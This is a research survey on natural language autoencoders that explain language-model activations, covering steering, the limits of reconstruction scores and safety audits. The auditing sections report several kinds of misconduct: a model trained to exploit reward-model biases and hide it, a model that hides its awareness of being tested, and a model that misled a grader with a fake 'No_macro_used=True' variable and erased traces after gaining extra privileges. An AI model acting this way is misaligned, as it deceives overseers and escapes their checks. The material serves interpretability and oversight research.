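A language model that had the original text would probably do well on all five evaluations, and secret words are a harder test. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied copies of four open models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Each model had three copies, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The prompts asked for the secret but contained none of these words, and the three copies read identical text.

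The explanations included a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions in that text, and another copy's word at 2.8% at most. A verbalizer that used only the text would have produced the same words for all three copies. The verbalizers were also trained only on the original models, not on these copies. This is some of the best evidence that explanations contain information from the activation.

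Longer training can help with this kind of information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, NLAs for Qwen3-8B kept getting better at revealing secret words for most of the training run, and at naming concepts that the researchers had added directly to the model's activations. Some auditing scores fell over the same period, even though reconstruction kept improving.

The same study tested whether explanations could reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the historical period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. It received either the text or explanations of four to eight activations from random points in the text. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text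 alone, so a stronger reader may not need the explanations.

### Describing the difference between two activations

Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave verbalizers activations made by adding and subtracting other activations. They began with analogies, such as the activation for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman". If the verbalizer handles this arithmetic sensibly, its explanation should mention "queen". Across four open models, the explanations named the correct word in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

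An explanation of "woman" might have mentioned "queen" anyway, so the researchers also looked at just the analogies where the added word's activation never produced the answer by itself. The combined activation still produced it in 77% to 82% of cases.

They then subtracted an original model's activation from that of a fine-tuned copy reading the same neutral prompt. The verbalizer's description of this difference should show what the fine-tuning changed. For most of the copies with secret words, the description included the word.

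It did less well on broader changes. The test used three copies of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned harmful behaviour from narrow training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. An agent tried to work out from the explanations what the training had done, and a grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67, while an agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. Activation oracles scored 3.18, and a method that combines several simpler ways of reading activation differences scored 3.55. The explanations usually began with the genre and format of a text and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, so the agent often mistook the genre for the main finding.

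Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B's NLA further on activation differences, with a bonus for naming the secret word. On copies it had not trained on, it named the word 35.8% of the time on average, up from 9.2%. The differences therefore contained information that the original NLA's descriptions left out, and training on reconstruction alone had not taught the NLA to describe them well.

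### Mathematics without written working

Language models can solve some mathematics problems without writing down any steps, so any intermediate work has to happen in their activations. An explanation that revealed this work would be informative about the model's computation as well as its input.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* includes a simple version of this test. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer each problem with just a number and explained the activation at the last token before the answer. A judge then checked whether the explanation mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula, though the model may have used a different one.

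In a stricter test, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B had to answer about 900 school competition problems immediately. Each model solved 45 of the 123 easiest. For Gemma, 84% of the explanations before a correct answer contained that answer, but only 42% made it stand out from other candidates. About three quarters contained at least a hint of working that could have led to the answer, and 16% looked like a series of steps. Only one of the explanations before Gemma's 78 wrong answers looked like a series of steps. Llama's results were similar.

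In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The explanation contained the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2.

Details like these can be smaller than the reconstruction error. In one test, researchers varied the price of a can of soup in a problem asking how many cans a person could buy for a dollar. For all three open NLAs, the average activation across these variants predicted the activations better than the NLA's reconstructions did. An FVE computed on the variants alone would therefore be negative, even though the same NLAs can have a high FVE on varied text. Gemma's reconstructions still reflected the changes in price, while those for Qwen2.5-7B apparently did not. Lower error might therefore make explanations of mathematical reasoning more useful, but a good FVE on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that an NLA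 can distinguish such similar states.

*NLA Thought Anchors* found a related pattern in Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to grade-school problems. Explanations contained the final answer more often when the model had answered correctly, and activations from incorrect solutions had about 30% more reconstruction error. But this was a small test on one model, and problem difficulty could explain both differences.

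### Steering with an edited explanation

If an explanation identifies something that affects the model's behaviour, changing the explanation should allow us to change the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, which Opus 4.6 normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". They took the explanation from the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers computed the difference:

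Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They then added a vector in this direction to the model's real activation *h* at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the size of the change relative to the length of the activation. Taking the difference between the two reconstructions cancels any errors they share.

With a large enough α, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA came from the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

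The word "mouse" was in the edited explanation, so the vector might have promoted that word in any context. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt gave a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations of one token in the system prompt and steered Opus 4.6 with the average difference from five explanations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. All the answers were still numbers, so the steering hadn't just made the model incoherent. But the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

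Šekrst and Geld accept that this state is causally connected to the model's choice, but question whether it is a belief about rewards. The vector may act like an added instruction that penalises even numbers, and a representation of the task or a tendency towards certain outputs would respond in the same way. They also point out that the evidence comes from the change in behaviour, which the reconstruction score doesn't measure.

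A random vector is also a fairly weak control, as a later experiment on mathematical mistakes showed. One problem was to find the smallest positive *n* such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. Gemma answered 561 instead of 6, and the explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, of which 561 is the smallest. After researchers edited this mistake out of the explanation and steered with the difference, Gemma gave the right answer. But across 65 promising cases, the matching edit corrected 11 answers and an edit from a different problem corrected 10, so almost any disturbance of this kind seems to have been enough to produce the corrections. The rhyme and reward experiments are more convincing because the behaviour changed in the specific way expected from the edit, but they would be stronger with unrelated edits as a control.

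### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a model's hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Those researchers first trained it on text about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this.

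The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the model and use tools. To win, it had to discover that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them, not just find individual quirks.

According to Anthropic, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time when it had an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The researchers trained the NLA, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for comparison, on general text that did not include the fictional paper.

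| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an SAE | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable gain | Win rate rises from under 3% to 12–15% |
| All training data | No reliable gain | Win rate rises |
| Pretraining text only | No reliable gain | No gain over search alone |

The auditor quickly found the fictional paper by searching for "reward model" when it had only the pretraining text. When it had all the data, it mostly searched data from the later stages of training and often missed the paper. The NLA helped connect a quirk to its cause but did not significantly increase the number of quirks found. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

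The comparison with the SAE is not quite equal because the researchers made the verbalizer from the misaligned model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the fictional paper. The verbalizer might receive an activation about chocolate in a recipe and add the link to reward models from memory. This would still help an auditor, because the target model has the same knowledge, but it wouldn't show that the activation contained the link.

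The choice of layer is some evidence against this explanation. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. Explanations from NLAs for a later layer often included specific biases but not reward models, although those NLAs presumably had the same knowledge in their weights. If the verbalizer had relied on memory alone, the layer should have mattered less. Most audits failed, with a win rate of 15%, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

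### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them as tests. Models sometimes say they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without saying so. In one test, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning a test, but an explanation of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

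To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens from each response. They counted the response as aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the explanations. They then changed the conditions in three ways that should affect whether the model believes it is being tested.

They first compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use. On ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for conversations on its Claude.ai website.

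The researchers next took the model's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested, subtracted its activations on a similar prompt without that statement, and used the difference to steer the model. Adding this difference increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on every evaluation, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

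The percentages themselves are hard to interpret because one explanation out of 50 is enough to count. If each explanation had an independent probability *p* of containing such a reference, the probability of at least one would be

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

A *p* of just 0.5% would give a rate of 22%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model mentioned its suspicion more often than the NLA measure detected it, probably because few of the 50 tokens came from the part of the response that mentioned it.

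Šekrst and Geld argue that these experiments don't show that the model believes it is being tested. Its activations might instead represent that a prompt is artificial or formatted like a benchmark. Any state that differs between tests and ordinary use would change in the same way.

This objection fully applies to the first comparison, because benchmark questions look different from most real requests. It also applies to the realistic rewrites, which remove the exam format along with the signs of a test. Steering is harder to explain this way because the prompt stays the same. But the steering vector may only add the topic of testing to the activations, in which case a verbalizer would probably mention testing even if the model didn't believe it was being tested.

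Some of the explanations don't describe the model as suspecting anything. The researchers counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as a sign of awareness, but a model can recognise a familiar format without considering why it has received the task. The sentence about a constructed scenario is a stronger claim, but none of the three experiments tests it directly.

The objection is compatible with the more modest conclusion that NLAs detect a difference between tests and ordinary use that doesn't appear in the model's output. This is useful for finding unrealistic tests. Researchers could separate the effect of the model's belief that it is being tested from the effect of the question's format by varying the two independently. For example, they could give the model an exam-style question with convincing evidence that a real customer needs the answer.

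Even if the model suspects a test, an auditor also needs to know whether the suspicion changed its behaviour. Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, tested a similar question with social pressure. Two open models answered survey questions with and without pressure, such as a claim that most people had chosen a certain option. Sood then used a simple classifier to recover information from the words of the explanations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored at least 0.98 for the model's answer and at least 0.81 for the direction of the pressure, where Sood could measure it, but only about 0.6 at best for whether the pressure had changed the answer. On one dataset, a probe using a single dimension of the activation scored 0.77 on this last question, compared with 0.58 for the explanations. The activations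 therefore contained evidence about the effect of the pressure that the explanations mostly left out.

### Use in audits

Anthropic has used NLAs to audit several of its own models before release. The most convincing findings are those that researchers could check by other means. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the explanations referred to that language well before the model switched to it. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

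In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator that returned 492 for a problem with the answer 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on its own result instead of the calculator's. The researchers then traced how SAE features influenced the model's answer and found that its earlier result had outweighed the calculator's.

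Other findings concern intentions, which are harder to confirm. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited them and added the variable "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. Separately, an early version of the model found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence, which the explanations described as an attempt to avoid detection. The transcripts confirm what the model did, but the explanations are the only evidence of its reasons.

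Researchers also used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about being graded, which the model does not always put into words.

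## What does a good reconstruction prove?

A good reconstruction proves that the explanation contains information about the activation. The text is the only input to the reconstructor that differs from one activation to the next. If the text were unrelated to the activation, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the mean, which gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0. An FVE reliably above 0 therefore has to come from information in the text. Information theory gives a minimum for how much information the text must contain, but this minimum doesn't depend on what the words mean to a person.

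### How much information the text must contain

Suppose an activation's values along one direction follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with variance σ², and the reconstruction has an average squared error of D. According to a standard result called the rate-distortion bound, the text must then contain at least ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits about that direction. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Since D/σ² equals 1 − FVE, an activation with *n* independent directions of equal variance needs at least

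(n/2) × log₂(1/(1 − FVE)) bits

For 100 directions and an FVE of 0.75, this is 50 × log₂ 4, or 100 bits. An FVE of 0.5 needs at least 50 bits, and 0.9 needs at least 166.

Real activations don't fit these assumptions. A Qwen2.5-7B activation has 3,584 numbers, and the released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for that model has a reported FVE of about 0.75. If the numbers were independent Gaussians of equal variance, reaching that FVE would take about 3,600 bits. A 500-token explanation would then have to carry about seven bits per token, which is probably more than fluent English can hold, because most words are fairly predictable from the ones before them. The NLA can reach the same FVE with fewer bits because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and because a Gaussian needs the most bits of any distribution with the same variance. For example, a direction in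 which activations take only two values needs at most one bit for a perfect reconstruction.

### How the score weights directions

Unequal variances make reconstruction easier, but they also let an explanation score well while leaving out low-variance directions. Suppose an activation has just two independent directions. One represents the subject of the text and has variance 9, and the other represents whether the model expects to be tested and has variance 1. A reconstructor that gets the subject exactly right and always guesses the mean for the other direction leaves an error of 1 out of a total variance of 10, so its FVE is 0.9.

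A perfectly accurate statement about testing could therefore add at most 0.1 to the score. If the verbalizer's statements about testing are right only half the time, the best reconstructor ignores them, so true statements score the same as false ones.

The text that uses its bits most efficiently wouldn't mention testing until the FVE was already high, at 0.8. Under the Gaussian bound, each bit used on a direction can cut its remaining error to a quarter, so the first bits should go where the error is largest. Reducing the subject's error from 9 to 1, the same as the error for testing, takes about 1.6 bits. The total error is then 2, which gives an FVE of 0.8.

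Variance is also a poor guide to importance, because a direction with little variance could still determine what the model does next. Working with sparse autoencoders, Lee and Heimersheim found that two errors of equal size can have very different effects on a model's output.

Two findings about real NLAs fit this picture. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim at a time in explanations from the Qwen2.5-7B NLA. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the 1,517 claims were detectably grounded, meaning that changing them made the reconstruction worse. The test misses many real dependencies, so 2% is a lower bound. Many of the details may also have been missing from the activations, since a probe recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject.

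*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that after the first 100 training steps, the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible technique for a maths problem and less useful for dating a book, even though reconstruction kept improving. The paper suggests that training may replace useful information with information that reduces the error more.

### Swapping the words

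Denamganaï proves a more general limit that applies even to perfect reconstructions. A reconstruction score doesn't depend on which words the verbalizer and reconstructor use for which meanings.

Suppose an activation is +1 when the model reads about a cat and −1 when it reads about a dog, and both are equally common. The verbalizer can write only "cat" or "dog". Now we swap the two words in its output and have the reconstructor swap them back before reading them.

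| Activation | Original text | Reconstruction | Swapped text | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (cat) | "cat" | +1 | "dog" | +1 |
| −1 (dog) | "dog" | −1 | "cat" | −1 |

Both versions have an error of 0, but someone who reads the swapped text is wrong every time. The swap also doesn't affect the score when the original verbalizer makes mistakes. If it writes the wrong word 10% of the time, and each mistake has a squared error of 4, the average squared error is 0.4. The variance is 1, so the FVE is 0.6. The FVE is still 0.6 after the swap, but the reader is right only 10% of the time instead of 90%.

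The proof for longer texts works in the same way. Let σ be any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one, without ever giving two texts the same replacement. The new verbalizer writes its explanation and applies σ, and the new reconstructor applies the reverse rule σ⁻¹ before reading:

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

Here AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor, and ∘ means the step on the right happens first. The two rules cancel, so every activation has the same reconstruction as before. The reader doesn't apply σ⁻¹, so they read different claims. If σ were chosen at random, the explanation would be no more useful to a reader than one from an unrelated conversation. Denamganaï concludes that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn anything true.

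This conclusion assumes that the score depends only on the path from the activation through the verbalizer's own text to the reconstruction, so it doesn't cover tests that edit the text first, such as Dingeto's. It also assumes that the reconstructor can undo the relabelling exactly, and that the reader takes the words at face value without knowing about the swap.

The proof also doesn't show that training ever produces a swapped NLA. As Denamganaï acknowledges, reconstruction and readability could still go together in the NLAs that people train. The training curves for Anthropic's NLAs suggest that they often do, but this empirical pattern has to be checked for each new NLA, because the score alone can't reveal an exception.

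### Identifying an activation and rejecting a false account

Even if every word keeps its ordinary meaning, an explanation can be good for one purpose and poor for another. Denamganaï distinguishes identification from discrimination. Identification means matching an explanation to the activation or conversation it belongs to. Discrimination means telling a true account of that conversation from a very similar false one.

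Suppose a user asks about trademark compliance. An explanation that mentions a business asking for legal advice is enough to distinguish this conversation from others about recipes or football, but not to tell whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright. An auditor usually needs to make the finer distinction, because a false account of a model's behaviour is still likely to be about the right conversation.

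The training loss compares each reconstruction with a single target activation, so it doesn't require the explanation to rule out a similar but false account. Denamganaï therefore predicted that NLAs would be good at identification and poor at discrimination. He reasons that two accounts differing in one claim are almost the same text, so a reconstructor that responds smoothly to text will turn them into almost the same vector. Accounts of different conversations differ in many places, so their vectors end up far apart. He leaves this as a conjecture, since an NLA could in principle be good at both.

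Picking one activation out of 1,000 also takes only about 10 bits of information. This helps explain how Chalnev's early system could find the right activation 95.7% of the time even though its descriptions got names and objects wrong.

### The lineup experiment

To test the prediction, Denamganaï used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. Each explanation described one activation near the end of a conversation. A language model read each conversation and wrote short accounts of its topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did.

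The same language model then edited each account into as many as eight rivals by changing one or two claims. In one case, a "reality-shifting adventure" became a "time-traveling adventure". A rival stayed in the test only if its new words were absent from the conversation and a judge that had read the conversation picked the original account over the rival in both orders of presentation. Both orders were needed because the judge had a strong tendency to pick whichever account came first.

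Each reader received a lineup containing the true account and its rivals, along with some evidence, such as the NLA explanation. Its score was the share of rivals that it ranked below the true account, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. But the lineup can give the answer away by itself, because an edited sentence may sound slightly less natural than the original. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation and measured how much the right evidence helped:

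gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (1 − score with shuffled evidence)

For example, a language model reading Qwen's explanations scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with the wrong one. The right explanation raised the score by 0.052, about 12% of the 0.437 needed to reach a perfect score.

The identification test used the same true accounts, but took the alternatives from other conversations. A third version paraphrased the true account and left the alternatives as written, to check whether readers were recognising the original phrasing instead of the facts. The table shows the gains for Qwen.

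| Reader and evidence | Identification | Close rivals | Close rivals, true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the transcript | 94.7% | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the explanation | 73.3% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen NLA's reconstructor, using the explanation | 58.4% | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma NLA's reconstructor, using the explanation | 63.6% | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Linear probe on the activation | 73.6% | 17.3% | 4.9% |

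To act as readers, the reconstructors turned the explanation and each account into vectors and chose the account whose vector was closest to the explanation's. Paraphrasing removed most of their gains on close rivals, and neither their remaining gains nor the probe's were distinguishable from zero. The language model kept its small gain, so it was getting some facts from the explanation. For Gemma, the language model gained 77% on identification, 26% on close rivals and 25% after paraphrasing.

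The reconstructor from Gemma's NLA had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, yet it did about as well as Qwen's own reconstructor, so a private code doesn't explain Qwen's poor results.

The transcript had to be the best evidence in this test because every account concerned facts in the conversation. The activation is computed from the conversation and the explanation from the activation, so neither can contain more information about those facts than the transcript does. The near-perfect score is also partly a result of the test's design, since a judge had already used the transcript to filter the rival accounts. But even a small model that only checks whether one text implies another gained 63% from the transcript, so the facts were easy to find there.

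It is harder to say where the details were lost. The probe also did badly, which suggests that many of them may not have been in the activation in a form that a simple method could read. Gemma's activation oracle had no reconstruction training, and its descriptions of the same activations gave the language model a gain of 19%, compared with 26% for the NLA's. The oracle was working outside its usual layers and with an unfamiliar request, but the comparison suggests that reconstruction training isn't the only cause of the loss. The experiment does show that a reader of an NLA's explanations can be nearly unable to reject a close falsehood even when the NLA has a good FVE.

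The gains are also approximate. An explanation from the wrong conversation may mislead a reader rather than merely fail to help, which would make the right one look more useful than it is. The rival explanations were edits by another language model, so the test doesn't measure how well a reader can catch the verbalizer's own mistakes.

### Did the hint change the answer?

Readers can learn the content of a conversation from its transcript, so an NLA would be more valuable if it revealed something about the model's processing that the transcript doesn't show. Denamganaï therefore ran a second test on whether a hint had changed a model's answer.

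The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Each question appeared once without a hint and once with each of four hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly hidden grading function. If a model answers B without a hint but D when the professor recommends D, the hint has changed its answer. In a matching control, the professor recommends B and the model still answers B. Both transcripts contain a hint followed by the recommended answer, so only the run without a hint shows whether the hint changed the answer.

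The readers chose between two accounts, one saying that the hint caused the model's answer and the other that the model would have given it anyway. There were 388 lineups for Qwen and 630 for Gemma. A reader who knew nothing about the model could do well by assuming that a hint had worked whenever it recommended a wrong answer. Denamganaï therefore also reported results for questions on which every hint was wrong.

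The activations did contain relevant information. A linear probe trained on them could separate the two cases. It scored 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. But none of the explanations taken just before the answer mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was coming. Readers of the explanations gained at most 8%, whether or not the lineups allowed the shortcut.

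This result applies to one position in the text, which Denamganaï chose because the probe worked best there for Qwen, so Qwen's probe scores may be slightly too high. Explanations from the last token of the hint did mention the hint's content, but equally in both cases, so they identified what the model had just read without showing whether it would change the answer.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar test on Qwen3-8B. The researchers gave the model 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to determine from the explanation whether it had. The judge's accuracy improved during the first 100 training steps, but neither more training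 nor better training methods improved it further.

The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. Denamganaï's probe results show that activations can contain at least some of it. In his test, as in Sood's work on social pressure, a simple probe found more of this information than readers could get from the explanations.

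### Describing what a state does

Both experiments test how much a reader can learn from an explanation. Šekrst and Geld ask which parts of an explanation its reconstruction score supports. They distinguish clauses that identify a state from clauses that characterise it by describing its role in the computation. In their example, an activation responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately". Citing those words identifies the state, while claiming that the model is softening bad news characterises it.

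One argument is that the reconstruction score measures only how well an explanation identifies the original vector. A clause that characterises that vector can affect the score only by changing the reconstructed vector, whether or not the clause is true.

Šekrst and Geld also consider a model that is asked "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" and has an internal state representing Texas. An explanation could call Texas "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". If the reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas from each phrase, both would get the same score. But the first phrase helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin, while the second is just another name for Texas. They acknowledge that this example is idealised, since a real reconstructor would produce somewhat different vectors from the two phrases.

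Some researchers prefer to test explanations by intervention. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude Haiku 3.5, asking it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, replacing it should not have changed the answer.

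This test can prove an explanation wrong, but it has its own limits. The features came from a second model that the researchers trained to imitate the original, and the two may compute things differently. The researchers reduced this problem by measuring the effect in the original model. The procedure also takes a lot of work for every prompt, and much of the appeal of a method like an NLA is that it takes less.

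The steering experiments in the NLA paper seem to count against Šekrst and Geld. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation changed the vector enough to alter the model's rhyme, so the descriptive words clearly mattered. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that each word picks out a different state, not that the state does what the word suggests.

Their reply is convincing, but they go too far when they call the score completely insensitive to characterising clauses. Suppose two activations both follow the word "sorry", but in one case the model is about to give bad news and in the other it is quoting a song. If the two activations differ, an explanation has to distinguish them to rebuild both, and a clause about the model's purpose may do that. Including such a clause then improves the score, but a true clause might not score better than a false one, because "the model is being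 gentle" and "the reader is probably upset" could separate the two cases equally well.

We don't know how often this happens in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much the error rose when they deleted individual claims, but they tested only claims about the input text. Šekrst and Geld suggest a way to test the others that takes fairly little work, which is to edit the clause about purpose and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the vector doesn't change, the score doesn't support that clause. If it does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. The test would need unrelated edits as a control.

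### Do the warm start and the penalty fix the meanings?

Developers of NLAs can object that the relabelling argument leaves out the warm start and the KL penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these two measures are enough in practice to keep the text interpretable.

Against a wholesale swap of meanings, this is a good reply. Suppose that after the warm start, the verbalizer in the example above writes the correct word 90% of the time. A version with "cat" and "dog" swapped would be right 10% of the time. The KL divergence between them is

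0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

The swap doesn't improve the reconstruction, so even a small penalty on this divergence favours the original words. The swapped version would also be hard to reach through training, because the reconstructor has learned the ordinary meanings too. If the verbalizer started using "dog" for cats before the reconstructor had adapted, the reconstruction error would rise.

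Tests on finished NLAs support this reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and each change caused only a small drop in FVE. If the words had arbitrary meanings shared only by the two parts, translation into French should have destroyed most of the information. The FVE of the original explanations could not have provided this evidence about meaning.

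But the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the warm start, whether or not the warm start was accurate. Zhang and Turner trained one NLA from a standard warm start and another from deliberately implausible explanations. Denamganaï reports that the two NLAs reached FVEs of 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge found 7.6% of the standard NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other's. The quality of the text depended heavily on the warm-start examples, even though the reconstruction scores barely differed.

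Šekrst and Geld therefore count the warm start and the penalty among the possible causes of what an explanation says, alongside the activation itself.

An explanation can also be false even when its words have their ordinary meanings. The language model in Denamganaï's lineups read the explanations as plain English, but they did little to help it tell a true account from a similar false one.

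## Why can false statements rebuild an activation?

Researchers have checked explanations from several NLAs against the input text and found that most of the specific claims were false. The explanations still rebuilt the activations well. Perhaps the reconstruction depends almost entirely on a few true statements, and the false ones contribute little. Or the false statements may also be informative, because they are close to the truth. There is some evidence for both.

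### True and false claims in the Opus 4.6 NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, including a passage about Korean historical records. Claude Haiku 4.5 then listed the claims checkable against the text, judged whether each was true, and sorted them by specificity. Haiku was generally reliable but made some mistakes. Zhang and Turner give these figures and compare the results with those of their own NLAs.

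| Kind of claim | Example | Share of such claims that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | A supposed quotation from the text | 24% |

Even the false claims were mostly related to the text. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that did not appear in the text.

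The researchers also deleted one claim at a time and gave the rest of the explanation to the reconstructor. On average, deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. False claims related to the text therefore seem to carry some information. But the results for individual explanations were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

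The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as Anthropic's NLAs trained, though we might expect it to fall if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose in three open models.

Repetition was a more practical sign of truth. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims from the final token also appeared at the earlier nine. True claims recurred more often than false ones. This makes sense if the verbalizer, when uncertain, produces a different name each time. But neighbouring activations are similar, so the same mistake can also recur.

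These findings all concern claims about the input. Nobody can look up whether a model was trying to mislead a grader, so the analysis gives no accuracy figure for claims about the model's thinking, and the same rules of thumb may not apply to them. A claim can also be false about the text but informative about the model. For example, a judge who saw only the text would count "rabbit" as an error in the explanation of the carrot couplet, even though Opus 4.6 went on to use it as the rhyme.

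### An NLA that started from false summaries

Zhang and Turner tested how much an NLA depends on the summaries in its warm start. They used Anthropic's released code to train several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used. The main runs differed only in the instructions Claude followed when writing the summaries.

In the first experiment, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", after the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every explanation. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. A sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, so the verbalizer could lower the error by using those tokens for something else.

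In the second experiment, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. One summary compared the momentum of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". This affection was harder to separate from the useful content, but only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% did after 200. At the end of training, two of 1,000 explanations still mentioned Carthage, both without affection, and one of these referred to Carthage College.

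Training can therefore remove useless content from the warm start. The third experiment tested whether training would also remove false content. Claude had to identify the same kinds of features as in a normal warm start and replace each with a related but completely false statement. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

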